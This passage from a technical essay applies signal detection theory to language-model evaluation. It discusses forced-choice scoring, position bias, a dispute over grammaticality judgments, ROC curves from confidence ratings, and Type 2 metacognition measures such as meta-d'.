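The formula requires the evidence for each option to be independent and all distractors to be equally plausible. Real tests often violate both conditions. If two of the four options are absurd, the model can eliminate them, and the question becomes a two-option choice. The model then scores 77% instead of 56%, and an evaluator who used the four-option formula would report a d' of about 1.75. Distractors that paraphrase each other have a similar effect. If all four wrong answers to a five-option question restate one misconception, the model will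 have nearly the same evidence for each, and they will act almost like a single distractor.

A forced-choice score also doesn't show how the model's knowledge is spread over the questions. On a four-option test, a model that knew half the answers for certain and guessed the rest would score 62.5%, the same as a model with a d' of about 1.2 on every question. Only further data, such as confidence ratings, could distinguish the two.

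Strong models all score close to 100% on forced-choice tests, which makes them hard to tell apart. With two options, a d' of 3 gives a score of 98.3% and a d' of 4 gives 99.8%, while unbiased yes-no answers would give 93.3% and 97.7%. On a forced-choice test of 100 pairs, two models with these d' values would differ by only one or two correct answers, which is too few to separate them reliably.

### Positions and labels

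Forced choice removes the threshold that the options share, but it doesn't remove a preference for one option's position or label. People have such preferences too. In *Human Decision Making Based on Variations in Internal Noise* (2013), listeners choosing among three intervals with identical sounds picked the first 38% of the time and the third only 29%. *Contradictory Behavioral Biases Result from the Influence of Past Stimuli on Perception* (2014) notes that a two-option test is independent of the observer's criterion only if the observer isn't biased toward one interval.

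A position preference works like a criterion on the difference X - Y, so the methods for yes-no questions apply again. Let H be the share of "first" answers when the first option is correct, and F the share of "first" answers when the second is correct. If the preference adds b to the evidence for whatever comes first, then:

H = Φ((d' + b)/√2)

F = Φ((-d' + b)/√2)

Subtracting the z-scores removes b:

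d' = [z(H) - z(F)]/√2

Suppose a model has a d' of 1.03 and a preference b of 1 for the first option. It picks the first option in 92.4% of the pairs where that is correct (H) and in 49.2% of the pairs where it is wrong (F). With a balanced answer key it scores 72%, five points less than it would without the preference. It would score 92% if the correct answer always came first and 51% if it always came second. Shuffling the options prevents these extremes, but the average stays at 72%, so an evaluator still needs H and F to recover the d' of 1.03. This formula covers only two options. For more than two, *On a signal detection approach to m-alternative forced choice with bias* (2014) fits the bias and the sensitivity together.

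An unbalanced answer key can even make a less biased model look worse. *Swedish Medical LLM Benchmark* (2025) includes a set of yes/no/maybe questions in which "yes" is correct disproportionately often. Many models leaned toward "yes" or "maybe", which raised their scores. Newer models tended to lean less toward "yes" and so scored lower.

An evaluator with access to token probabilities can cancel the preference within each pair of sentences. Pasternak (2026), in *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models*, presented each pair in both orders and summed the log-probabilities of the two correct letters and, separately, of the two incorrect ones. A constant preference for "A" adds the same amount to both sums. This method works whether the preference is for the letter or for the first position, but it doesn't reveal which.

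### Cues in the options

A model can sometimes find the right answer without knowing anything about the question. TruthfulQA is a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions, and in one multiple-choice version each question has one correct answer and four or five incorrect ones. The original procedure scored each answer separately by its probability. Later users often showed all the options at once, and because many of the wrong answers were paraphrases of each other, a model could do well by picking the odd one out. *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* (Evans, Chua and Lin, 2025) therefore introduced a version with one correct and one incorrect answer per question, similar in length and form where possible.

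They compared the same models on both versions and concluded that past models had probably not exploited the cue much, because the scores correlated very highly and nearly all the models did better with two options. The improvement is weak evidence for this, since scores should rise with fewer options anyway. Guessing alone yields 50% with two options and at most 20% with five, and under the formula a model with a d' of 1.03 would rise from 50% with five options to 77% with two. The high correlation is stronger evidence, although models that all exploited the cue to a similar degree would also have ranked in the same order on both versions.

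A more direct check is to remove the question and see whether the model can still choose correctly. Pasternak's sentence pairs normally came with a context that determined which sentence was better. Without the context, the larger models still scored slightly above chance, so the sentences themselves contained some cue to the answer. Scores with the context were much higher, so that cue can't be the main explanation for them.

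### Statements shown alone

Forced choice removes the effect of how readily a model accepts statements, which makes it fair to models A and B but also hides the difference between them. Both score 77%, although model A accepts 60% of false statements shown alone and model B rejects 60% of true ones. Under the equal-variance model, in about half of the pairs model A gets right, it would also have accepted the false statement if shown it alone, and in about half of the pairs model B gets right, it would have rejected the true statement if shown it alone.

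Düvel and Kopiez (2022), in *The paired A–Not A design within signal detection theory*, explain why no analysis of forced choices can recover a bias toward one answer. Their example is a study of whether listeners can tell an original guitar amplifier from a digital simulation. In a forced choice, listeners know that they will hear one of each, so they classify both correctly or both incorrectly. Someone inclined to call everything original cannot do so. The study used single recordings because people normally hear only one version of a piece. Similarly, users of language models often have one claim to check and no false counterpart to compare it with.

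A correct choice also doesn't show that the model would give the answer unprompted. A model asked for the capital of a small country might pick the right city from a list of four because it recognises that the other three are elsewhere. Without the list, it would have to produce the name itself and might name the largest city instead. The list also takes away the option of saying that it doesn't know.

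### Are these sentences grammatical?

A dispute among linguists shows how much can depend on the test format. In *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023) tested three OpenAI models on 80 English sentences, half of them grammatical, covering eight constructions such as adjective order and nested clauses. They asked each model "Is the following sentence grammatically correct in English?" ten times for each sentence.

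The models were right 56% to 59% of the time and answered "yes" to 75% of the questions overall. None of them scored above 50% on ungrammatical sentences, and people did far better. Dentella and colleagues concluded that the models were biased toward "yes" and insensitive to the violations.

Because the test was balanced, the accuracy and the share of "yes" answers are enough to calculate H and F. The last column applies the √2 rule.

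| Model | Accuracy | H | F | d' | c | Predicted two-option score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| davinci2 | 59.0% | 0.690 | 0.510 | 0.47 | -0.26 | 63% |
| davinci3 | 55.6% | 0.947 | 0.835 | 0.64 | -1.30 | 68% |
| ChatGPT | 57.0% | 0.820 | 0.680 | 0.45 | -0.69 | 62% |

The least accurate model, davinci3, has the highest estimated d', though with only 80 sentences the difference may be chance. It answered "no" to 17% of the ungrammatical sentences and 5% of the grammatical ones. So it had some sensitivity, and its score below 50% on ungrammatical sentences mostly reflects a threshold that favors "yes". *The Application of Signal Detection Theory to Acceptability Judgments* (2020) describes the same bias in people who are reluctant to call any sentence unacceptable. But all three values of d' are low, so removing the bias would not have produced good results.

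Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024), in *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, objected that the question tests whether a model knows what "grammatically correct" means, as well as whether it knows grammar. They paired each sentence with one that differed only in the relevant feature (a minimal pair) and checked whether davinci2 and davinci3 assigned a higher probability to the grammatical one. Both models had perfect or nearly perfect scores on every construction except the nested clauses, where people had also scored only 47%. The more probable a model found a sentence relative to its counterpart, the more often people had called that sentence grammatical.

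They also questioned the answer key. For example, it counts sentences like "Gary still perhaps drives to work" as ungrammatical, but 43% of the human participants accepted them. They then repeated the direct question in the wording the human participants had seen, which asked for C (correct) or N (not correct). The bias toward "yes" disappeared in every model but davinci2. Davinci3 still stayed near chance, as expected from its low d'. Two newer models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, scored higher than people.

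The ceiling results come from few items. The original set had ten sentences per construction, and with ten pairs, a model whose true accuracy was 74% would have a 5% chance of a perfect score. Luck is unlikely to explain the overall result, because it was consistent across constructions, but a perfect score on a single construction is weak evidence of how well a model has mastered it.

### The reply, and what a pair has in common

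The original team replied in Leivada, Günther and Dentella (2024), *Reply to Hu et al*, and at greater length in Leivada, Dentella and Günther (2024), *Evaluating the Language Abilities of Large Language Models vs. Humans*. Their main point was that people had judged single sentences while the models were tested on pairs. They argued that if probability reflects grammaticality, some probability cut-off should separate the grammatical sentences from the ungrammatical ones. The best cut-off they found in Hu and colleagues' data classified only 60% of the sentences correctly for davinci2 and 58% for davinci3. For 13 other models, the best cut-offs classified between 55% and 61% correctly.

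The original team also objected that more than half of the sentences in the new test were not from the original study, that Hu and colleagues had no human data of the same kind as the models' probabilities, and that they had counted the reply "I will be meeting with John and Karen C" as a valid "C". When the original team counted such replies as errors, people again beat davinci2 and davinci3. The newer models did better, but the original team pointed out that the test sentences had been online by then and might have influenced those models' results.

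The complaint about coding is fair. So is the point about single sentences, since a teacher marking an essay has no corrected version of each sentence to compare it with. But the failed search for a cut-off doesn't show that the models lack grammatical knowledge. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025) explain in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* that a sentence's probability depends on how likely its message is as well as on its grammar. For example, the small model GPT-2 assigns a lower probability to "The moons emerge" than to the ungrammatical "The moon emerge", presumably because people seldom write about several moons.

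Two sentences in a minimal pair have nearly the same message, so their log-probabilities rise and fall together. Hu and colleagues confirmed this on large sets of English and Chinese pairs. It violates the independence assumption behind the √2 rule. If ρ is the correlation between the two pieces of evidence, the rule becomes:

share correct = Φ(d'/√(2(1 - ρ)))

If the best cut-off classifies 60% of single sentences correctly, d' is about 0.51. The same d' gives 64% accuracy when sentences are paired at random, 87% when the two scores in a pair have a correlation of 0.9, and 95% when the correlation is 0.95. A model can therefore separate single sentences poorly and still choose almost perfectly within pairs. When Hu and colleagues pooled the sentences from several datasets, the AUC was never above 0.75, even after corrections for length and word frequency, while accuracy within pairs was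 about 80%.

A matched pair cancels the threshold and the effects of everything else the two items share, such as topic, length and rare words. This helps when testing whether a model has learned a rule, but it's a disadvantage when predicting how the model will judge a sentence on its own, where it has to adjust for these factors itself.

### Asking for a choice and comparing probabilities

The dispute mixes two separate changes. One is using two sentences instead of one. The other is measuring the probability of a sentence instead of the model's answer to a question about it.

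| | One sentence | Two sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the model | "Is this sentence correct?" (Dentella and colleagues) | "Which sentence is better, 1 or 2?" |
| Read the sentence's probability | Is it above a cut-off? (Leivada and colleagues) | Which is more probable? (Hu and colleagues, 2024) |

Hu and colleagues' main test in 2024 differed from the original study in both respects, so we can't tell from comparing the two which change mattered more. Only the top right cell is a forced choice in the usual sense. Comparing probabilities avoids bias toward answer letters or positions because it uses neither, but the result depends on how likely the model is to write each sentence.

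Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, had already tested the changes separately on six older models. Using pairs such as "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied", they asked the models about each sentence alone, asked which of the two was better, and compared the probabilities the models gave the sentences. Overall, comparing probabilities generally worked as well as asking questions or better, and comparing two sentences revealed more of the models' abilities than judging one at a time.

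Pasternak's study repeats the comparison with 17 newer models of between 600 million and 35 billion parameters. It tests whether they understand the stress placed on words in a sentence. For example, a speaker can answer "Who did Phil give a book to?" with "Phil gave a book to the SENATOR" but not with "Phil gave a BOOK to the senator". Pasternak wrote 282 such pairs and marked the stress in eight ways, including capitals, bold and italics.

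Comparing probabilities gave scores above chance for every model. It worked better than forced choice in the smaller models but worse in some larger ones. The three best results all came from forced choice, and the highest was 95.3%, from Gemma 4 31B. Pasternak suggests that models rarely write stress marks unless the text already contains some, which makes both sentences improbable and the comparison noisy. In a forced choice, the marks are already in the prompt, so it matters less whether the model would have written them.

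To test this, Pasternak replaced the usual marks with random strings of punctuation, which a model would be even less likely to write. As predicted, accuracy fell more for probabilities than for forced choice. Forced choice was significantly better in twelve combinations of model and prompt, up from five. The result supports the explanation, but it comes from a single linguistic phenomenon.

Yes-no questions generally did worse than forced choice, and with the random marks they stayed close to chance. A bias toward "yes" can't explain the gap, because Pasternak counted a pair as correct if the margin for "Yes" over "No" was higher for the good sentence than for the bad one, which cancelled any constant bias. The √2 advantage can't explain it either, because both methods compared two sentences. The models must have had better evidence when the sentences appeared side by side, perhaps because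 the contrast made clear what the question was about. Pasternak acknowledges that a different yes-no prompt might have narrowed the gap. But with these prompts, d' differed between the two formats, and a forced-choice score would have overestimated how well the models judge one sentence at a time.

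## Confidence ratings and the full ROC curve

On a rating scale, the model gives each statement a graded answer, such as "probably true" instead of just "true". It still judges one statement at a time, as in a yes-no test, but a single test gives several points on the ROC curve instead of one. Forced choice gives none, because it cancels the threshold.

### One test, several thresholds

Suppose a model rates 100 true and 100 false statements as follows:

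| Rating | True statements | False statements |
|---|---|---|
| Certainly true | 50 | 10 |
| Probably true | 30 | 25 |
| Probably false | 15 | 35 |
| Certainly false | 5 | 30 |

The model needs more evidence for "certainly true" than for "probably true", so the boundary between these two ratings is a threshold. The other two boundaries are thresholds as well. In general, a scale with k steps has k - 1 of them, as *Estimating Signal Detection Models with regression using the brms R package* points out. To find H and F at a threshold, we add up all the ratings above it:

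| Ratings counted as "true" | F | H | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only "certainly true" | 0.10 | 0.50 | 1.28 | +0.64 |
| "Certainly true" and "probably true" | 0.35 | 0.80 | 1.23 | -0.23 |
| All except "certainly false" | 0.70 | 0.95 | 1.12 | -1.08 |

If the ratings work like thresholds, c should change a lot from row to row and d' only a little. *Rating Experiment* (Tan and Pizlo, 2005) shows this pattern in a memory test with six ratings, from a confident "old" to a confident "new". Across the five thresholds, c ran from +1.58 to -1.05, while d' stayed between 0.88 and 1.05.

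The simplest way to estimate the AUC is to join the points with straight lines, from (0, 0) to (1, 1), and measure the area underneath. In the example, this trapezoid method gives 0.79. This equals the 69% of true-false pairs in which the true statement has the higher rating, plus half of the 19% that are ties.

The trapezoid method underestimates the AUC when the scale is coarse, because the straight lines lie below the curve. If the model had the same evidence but used only two ratings, with the threshold in the middle, the area would be about 0.73. Two models that use different numbers of ratings can therefore differ in trapezoid AUC even if they are equally sensitive.

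### When one curve is wider

In the example, d' falls from 1.28 to 1.12 as the threshold becomes more lenient. With 100 statements of each kind, this drop could easily be chance. It would also occur if the two bell curves had unequal variance (different widths), with the curve for true statements being the wider one.

To see why, put the curve for false statements at 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and the curve for true statements at μ with a standard deviation of σ. For a threshold at k, z(F) is -k and z(H) is (μ - k)/σ. Combining the two gives:

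z(H) = μ/σ + z(F)/σ

So if we plot z(H) against z(F), the points lie on a straight line, called the z-ROC. Its slope s is 1/σ, the standard deviation of the evidence for false statements divided by that for true ones. A slope of 1 means the two standard deviations are equal, and a slope below 1 means the evidence for true statements varies more.

The best-fitting line through the three points in the example is z(H) = 1.18 + 0.91 · z(F). The slope of 0.91 corresponds to a σ of about 1.10. Since d' now depends on the threshold, we need a measure of sensitivity that takes both widths into account:

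d_a = √(2/(1 + s²)) × [z(H) - s · z(F)]

This is the distance between the centres of the curves, divided by the root mean square of their standard deviations. Any point on the fitted line gives the same result, here 1.23. When s is 1, d_a equals d'. The AUC of the fitted curve is Φ(d_a/√2), or 0.81, slightly more than the trapezoid estimate.

Ignoring unequal variance can lead to wrong conclusions about prompts and training. Suppose the false statements centre on 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and the true statements centre on 1.5 with a standard deviation of 1.25. A strict threshold at 1.5 gives a d' of 1.5, and a lenient one at 0 gives a d' of 1.2. If a prompt moved the model from the strict threshold to the lenient one, an evaluator with only yes-no answers might report that the prompt had made the model less sensitive, when it had only made the model readier to say "true".

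Estimating the slope takes a lot of data. The brms tutorial fits ratings from a memory experiment in which each person judged 150 old and 150 new words. For one participant, the estimated standard deviation for old words was 1.24, with a 95% interval from 0.89 to 1.69, so the standard deviations for old and new words could still have been equal. Only the combined data from all 48 participants clearly showed a larger standard deviation for old words, at about 1.3. A slope of 0.91 estimated from 200 statements is therefore not evidence of unequal variance.

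The tutorial also discusses lapses of attention on some trials as one possible cause. The old words are then a mixture of those that got a proper judgment and those that didn't, and the mixture is more spread out than either group. True statements could form a similar mixture for a language model if it knows some of them very well and others hardly at all.

In *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, Cacioli (2026) estimated slopes for four small open models, treating correctly answered questions as signal trials. On trivia questions, the slopes ranged from 0.78 for Mistral-7B-Instruct to 1.18 for Llama-3-8B-Base. These numbers depend heavily on how the analyst turns continuous probabilities into ratings. Cacioli's earlier paper, *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, divided the range of log-probabilities into 20 equal-width intervals and found a slope of 0.78 for Llama-3-8B-Base. The later paper used eight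 intervals with equal numbers of answers and found a slope of 1.18 for the same model, dataset and temperature. It also corrected scoring errors, but that changed this slope by less than 0.01, so the intervals are the more likely cause of the difference. The choice of intervals determines whether the model's confidence appears to vary more among its right answers or its wrong ones.

### Is knowledge all or none?

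Signal detection theory assumes that evidence comes in degrees. Threshold theories assume instead that a respondent either knows whether a statement is true or has no information about it and guesses. "Threshold" has a different meaning here and refers to a fixed point between knowing and not knowing, which the respondent cannot move.

These theories predict a straight ROC. Suppose a respondent knows 45% of the true statements and 45% of the false ones, and guesses "true" for a share g of the rest. Then H is 0.45 + 0.55g and F is 0.55g. H is 0.45 higher than F however often the respondent guesses "true", so the points lie on a straight line.

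If evidence is graded, the ROC should be curved. According to *Relative judgment theory and the mediation of facial recognition*, experiments on human recognition memory almost always find that it is. The points in the example also lie on a curve. A straight line through the outer two would give an H of 0.69 at the middle point's F of 0.35, but the measured H is 0.80.

A curved ROC from ratings is weaker evidence than it seems, however, because all-or-none knowledge can produce exactly the same ratings:

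| Rating | Known true | Known false | Guesses, for either kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainly true | 40 | 0 | 10 |
| Probably true | 5 | 0 | 25 |
| Probably false | 0 | 20 | 15 |
| Certainly false | 0 | 25 | 5 |

This respondent knows 45 of the 100 statements of each kind and treats all the others alike. Adding its ratings for the guesses to those for the known statements reproduces the original table, with 50, 30, 15 and 5 for true statements and 10, 25, 35 and 30 for false ones. The ROC is curved only because the respondent sometimes says "probably" about things it knows. So the curve refutes the all-or-none view only if we assume the respondent always gives an extreme rating when it knows the answer.

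A test without this assumption would use yes-no answers instead of confidence ratings and move the threshold another way, such as by telling the model that most of the statements are true. The all-or-none view then predicts a straight ROC curve regardless of how the respondent uses rating scales.

Cacioli's z-ROCs also can't show whether the theory is right. A straight line accounted for at least 98% of the variation in z(H), as expected from bell curves. But a line would also account for about 97% if a respondent knew 45% of the true statements and guessed on everything else, measured at false-alarm rates of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. The line fits well in both cases because the z-scores rise together.

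### Three sources of ratings

An evaluator can measure the model's confidence by asking the model to state it, reading it from the token probabilities, or repeating the question many times and counting how often each answer appears.

Token probabilities give the most detailed confidence ratings. Nearly every statement has its own answer margin, so the threshold can go almost anywhere, and the ROC is complete even if all the margins fall on one side of zero. The probabilities also require no extra text. But they reflect wording as well as truth, which is a particular problem when the model writes its own answer. In *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, Cacioli found that correct answers from the answer key were mostly no more probable than the model's own wrong answers, although they were much more probable than randomly chosen wrong ones. The models had information about which answers were right, but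 the fluency of their own errors hid it.

Reasoning models cause another difficulty because they have often settled on an answer while reasoning, before they write it. The probability of the final answer is then close to 1 even if the model was unsure earlier. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, usually read the probabilities after 95% of the reasoning instead. On one set of hard questions this was too early, and the AUC for telling right answers from wrong ones was only 0.52, compared with 0.58 at the end of the reasoning.

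Repeated sampling needs no access to logits. If a model says "true" in 14 of 20 runs, its rating is 0.7. When the model answers in a single word, this rating roughly estimates a probability that the logits would give exactly. The rating is least informative when the model is fairly sure. A model gives the same answer in all ten runs 93% of the time with a margin of 5 and 99.7% of the time with a margin of 8, so it is hard to distinguish the two margins from ten runs. When the model reasons before answering, sampling may add information, because different runs can follow different lines of reasoning.

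Stated confidence is the cheapest source without logits, and for many widely used models it is the only practical one.

| Source | Cost for 200 statements | If logits are unavailable |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 200 short calls | Impossible |
| Repeated sampling, 20 runs | 4,000 calls, each with its own reasoning if the model reasons | Still works, with at most 21 different ratings |
| Stated number or words | 200 calls, or 400 if the rating is a separate question | Still works, but depends on how the model uses the scale |

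Kumaran compared stated confidence and token probabilities on the same answers. Four models answered multiple-choice questions without reasoning and then rated their confidence, either on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain" or with a number from 0 to 100. Across the models and two datasets, the AUC for telling right answers from wrong ones was 0.53 to 0.65 for the verbal ratings, 0.51 to 0.68 for the numerical ratings, and 0.62 to 0.80 for the token probabilities. When the models used reasoning, token probabilities lost their advantage, and stated confidence did better in four of the seven comparisons. These are Type 2 results, so the ranking of the measures might differ for ratings of true and false statements.

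*From Atomic Evidence to Logical Composition* (2026) compares all three sources in small Llama models on questions whose answer options combine several claims. Token probabilities from a choice between two options led to the best final answers overall, ahead of repeated sampling, stated scores from 0 to 10, and token probabilities from separate true-false questions. Part of this advantage may come from the paired format, since showing the options side by side can itself improve the evidence.

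### Round numbers

A rating scale removes the dependence on a single threshold, but the ROC can still depend on how the model uses the scale. Adding ten points to every rating doesn't change the ROC, because the statements stay in the same order. But a model that gives most statements the same rating loses information, and one that rates some topics more generously than others adds noise.

Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to answer questions and rate their confidence from 0 to 100. Each model used only 15 to 28 of the 101 possible values, and its three most common values made up 78% to 92% of its ratings. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a rating of 100 in 68% of cases, GPT-5.2 most often gave 95, and two Llama 4 models favored 90.

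The habit persisted on unusual scales. When the scale ran from 3 to 38, only 7 of the 36 permitted values were multiples of five, yet these made up 58% to 68% of the ratings. Between 9% and 21% of the replies were well outside the permitted range. When the scale ran from 60 to 100, with 60 meaning no confidence, the models still gave ratings near the top. They seem to have picked familiar numbers for "confident" without fully adjusting to the scale.

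Such bunching can bring an ROC close to the chance line. On a set of exam questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a rating of 100 to 66% of its answers and got 83% of those right, barely more than its overall 82%. The rating of 100 therefore covers about 67% of its right answers and 62% of its wrong ones. Even if its other ratings separated the remaining right and wrong answers perfectly, the AUC could not exceed 0.59.

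The same calculation gives a maximum AUC of about 0.64 on the other two sets of questions. But Dai and Wang report an average AUC of 0.79 for this model, which is impossible given their other figures, and it isn't clear which numbers are wrong. The bunching is more believable, because Kumaran found it too. On one dataset, Gemma 4 31B rated its confidence at 100 for more than 98% of its answers.

Dai and Wang recommend a scale from 0 to 20, which did better than 0 to 100 in all seven models they tested (the original six and a smaller one). The improvement was modest. GPT-5.2's score rose from 0.92 to 0.95 on a measure of Type 2 efficiency based on meta-d', where 1 means that the ratings use all the available information. Besides the problem with the AUC, the comparison doesn't isolate the quality of the ratings, because changing the scale also moves the threshold for a high rating. Their calculation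 counts a rating as high if it lies above a fixed share of the range, such as 90%. Ten ratings pass this cut-off on a scale from 0 to 100, but only the top one does on a scale from 0 to 5. A shorter scale is easy to try, but an evaluator should check how often the model uses each value before trusting any summary of the ratings.

### Confidence and commitment

Even well-spread ratings might not be estimates of how likely an answer is to be correct. Kumaran tested whether they are. A model answered a question. In a separate call, it saw the question and its answer and rated how likely the answer was to be correct. In a further call, it decided whether to give the answer to a fictitious user or to abstain, in which case the user would see "I don't know". The prompts did not mention abstaining until after the model had stated its confidence.

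Kumaran then calculated two AUCs from the same ratings, one for telling right answers from wrong ones and one for telling the answers the model would later keep from those it would withhold. Across 46 combinations of model, dataset, prompt and rating format, the second AUC was higher by 0.16 on average. The gap was about as large in the four model configurations with reasoning as in the four without. There was no reliable gap when token probabilities were used instead of ratings.

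The gap alone doesn't prove that stated confidence measures something other than correctness. Suppose a model states its best estimate of its chance of being right and abstains whenever the estimate is below 60%. The estimate then predicts the decision perfectly, with an AUC of 1, but predicts correctness less well, because some answers with a 90% chance of being right are wrong.

To deal with this, Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that could be predicted linearly from the token probabilities. In the models without reasoning, when the ratings were in words, the remainder still predicted abstention (median AUC 0.64) but no longer predicted correctness (0.49). Kumaran concludes that stated confidence partly reflects a readiness to commit to an answer that is separate from the evidence for it. Kumaran argues that if stated confidence were only a noisy estimate of correctness, the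 remainder would be noise and would predict neither abstention nor correctness.

But noise can predict abstention if the model acts on it. A model that underrates a correct answer is more likely to withhold it, even though the error is unrelated to whether the answer is right. The confidence rating and the decision came from separate calls, but both showed the model the same question and answer, so it could have made the same misjudgment twice. The analysis can't distinguish this from a separate readiness to commit. In either case, stated confidence reflects something that affects whether the model answers and is unrelated to whether it is right.

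The activations of Gemma 4 31B can be used to predict whether it will abstain before abstaining is mentioned. Kumaran trained probes on the activations just after the model's answer. A probe for whether the model would later abstain reached an AUC of 0.94, compared with 0.66 for a probe for whether the answer was correct. Kumaran also found a direction in the activations that was associated with stated confidence but not with token probabilities. Pushing the activations toward low confidence along this direction made the model abstain more often, so the direction has a causal effect on abstention, at least in this model. In Gemma 3 27B, the directions for stated confidence and token probability were too similar to test separately.

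## Whether a model can tell its right answers from its wrong ones

A user who can't check every answer needs to know which ones to doubt. A model's confidence helps only if it tends to be lower when the model is wrong. Type 2 sensitivity measures how well that confidence separates the model's right answers from its wrong ones.

To draw a Type 2 ROC, we treat a model's right answers as signal trials and its wrong answers as noise trials. The Type 2 hit rate is the share of right answers with confidence above some threshold, and the Type 2 false-alarm rate is the share of wrong answers above it. The area under the curve is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one.

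### Calibrated and useless

Many studies report calibration instead. A calibrated model is right about 70% of the time when its confidence is 70%, and likewise at other levels. The usual summary is the expected calibration error. To compute it, an evaluator groups answers by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each gap by the size of its group.

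Cacioli describes two hypothetical models, here called C and D, that show what this number misses:

| | Accuracy | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong | Calibration error | Type 2 AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model C | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0 | 0.5 |
| Model D | 80% | 95% | 60% | 0.16 | 1 |

Model C is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence never changes, so a user can't tell which tenth of its answers to doubt. Dayan (2023), in *Metacognitive Information Theory*, compares such a respondent to a forecaster who gives the year's average chance of rain every day. Model D is overconfident, yet a user can identify every error from its confidence.

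Model D's confidence scores are also easy to correct. An evaluator could treat 95% as 100% and 60% as 0%, which would remove the calibration error and leave the AUC at 1. Model C can't be helped by any relabelling of this kind.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower is better. Model D does have the better score, at 0.074 against 0.090 for model C. But Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, break the Brier score down into calibration, the separation of right from wrong answers, and a term that depends only on accuracy, so a difference in the score could come from any of the three.

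The starting point for language models is *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), in which Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues studied Anthropic models with up to 52 billion parameters. In one method, a model wrote an answer and then judged whether it was true or false, and the probability it assigned to "True" served as its confidence. In another, the researchers trained an extra output to predict from the question alone whether the model would answer correctly.

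After training only on trivia questions, this predictor reached an AUC of 0.86 on new trivia and 0.93 on arithmetic. Its Brier score was worse on arithmetic (0.19 against 0.15) because its probabilities were poorly calibrated there, even though it ranked the questions well. The ability carried over less well to a story-completion task, where the AUC was only 0.61. When the models judged their own written answers, adding worked examples to the prompt mainly improved calibration and did little for the AUC.

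A model could reach a high AUC by learning which questions are hard for everyone, without having access to its own state of knowledge. Kadavath and colleagues checked this with two models of similar ability and different training data. Each predictor was slightly better at forecasting its own model's performance than the other model's, so it had some information specific to its own model.

### How much confidence could reveal

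The Type 2 AUC has a problem of its own. It depends on how well the model does the original task. Suppose a model guesses at random on true-false questions. Its right answers are flukes, and no confidence rating could separate them from the wrong ones. With better evidence, the best possible AUC rises. For an unbiased model under the equal-variance assumption, with a finely graded confidence scale, it is:

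| d' | Share correct | Best Type 2 AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.50 |
| 1 | 69% | 0.66 |
| 2 | 84% | 0.80 |
| 3 | 93% | 0.90 |

An AUC of 0.80 is therefore the highest possible for a model with a d' of 2, but low for one with a d' of 3.

Fleming and Lau explain why subtracting the z-scores of the Type 2 rates doesn't give a valid Type 2 d'. The subtraction assumes that the evidence behind right answers and the evidence behind wrong answers both follow bell curves. If the evidence for true and false statements follows bell curves, that assumption is false. A right answer of "true" can only come from the part of the true-statement curve above the criterion, so the evidence behind those answers follows a bell curve with one side cut off.

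Psychologists use meta-d' instead. It is the d' that an ideal rater, whose ratings use all the evidence behind its answers, would need in order to produce the observed ratings. The calculation has five steps:

1. Calculate d' and c from the answers, ignoring the confidence ratings.
2. Calculate the Type 2 ROC from the ratings.
3. For each possible value of d', keeping the ratio of c to d' fixed, work out the Type 2 ROC of an ideal rater.
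4. Find the value whose curve best fits the observed one. This value is meta-d'.
5. Divide meta-d' by d'.

Suppose an unbiased model has a d' of 2 and its Type 2 ROC has an area of 0.66. An ideal rater would need a d' of about 1 to reach that area, so the model's meta-d' is about 1 and the ratio of meta-d' to d' is 0.5. A ratio of 1 would mean that the confidence ratings use all the evidence that went into the answers.

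The ratio can exceed 1 if a rater gets new information after answering. Questions of uneven difficulty can also raise it, as an extreme case in Dayan's paper shows. In that case, a respondent knows some answers for certain, guesses the rest, and knows which are which. If it knows 68% and guesses 32%, it gets 84% right, as a model with a d' of 2 would. Its Type 2 AUC is about 0.90, which corresponds to a meta-d' of 3 and a ratio of 1.5. The ratio is above 1 because the equal-variance model describes the respondent's knowledge badly, not because its ratings are better than ideal.

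### Three models and three two-way tasks

Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, calculated the ratio for GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508. The models judged whether a piece of text was positive or negative, whether a sentence came from speech or writing, and whether a sentence was missing a "the". They judged each item in a separate conversation, giving an answer and a confidence rating from 1 to 5. Each model judged 20,000 items in the sentiment task and 10,000 in each of the other two.

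| Task | Model | d' | meta-d' | Ratio | Type 2 AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative | GPT-5 | 3.24 | 2.77 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| | DeepSeek | 3.24 | 2.25 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| | Mistral | 3.27 | 2.94 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Speech or writing | GPT-5 | 2.31 | 2.00 | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| | DeepSeek | 2.52 | 1.65 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| | Mistral | 2.30 | 1.77 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| Missing "the" | GPT-5 | 2.84 | 2.35 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
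| | DeepSeek | 1.26 | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| | Mistral | 1.24 | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.55 |

Every ratio and its entire 95% interval are below 1. All three models had useful confidence ratings, but the ratings carried less information than the answers did. The ratio can't be used to identify the cause because, according to Fleming and Lau, noise in the evidence behind a rating and inconsistent use of the scale both lower meta-d', and the measure can't separate them. Servajean and Servajean used only stated ratings, and the models' token probabilities might have separated right answers from wrong ones better.

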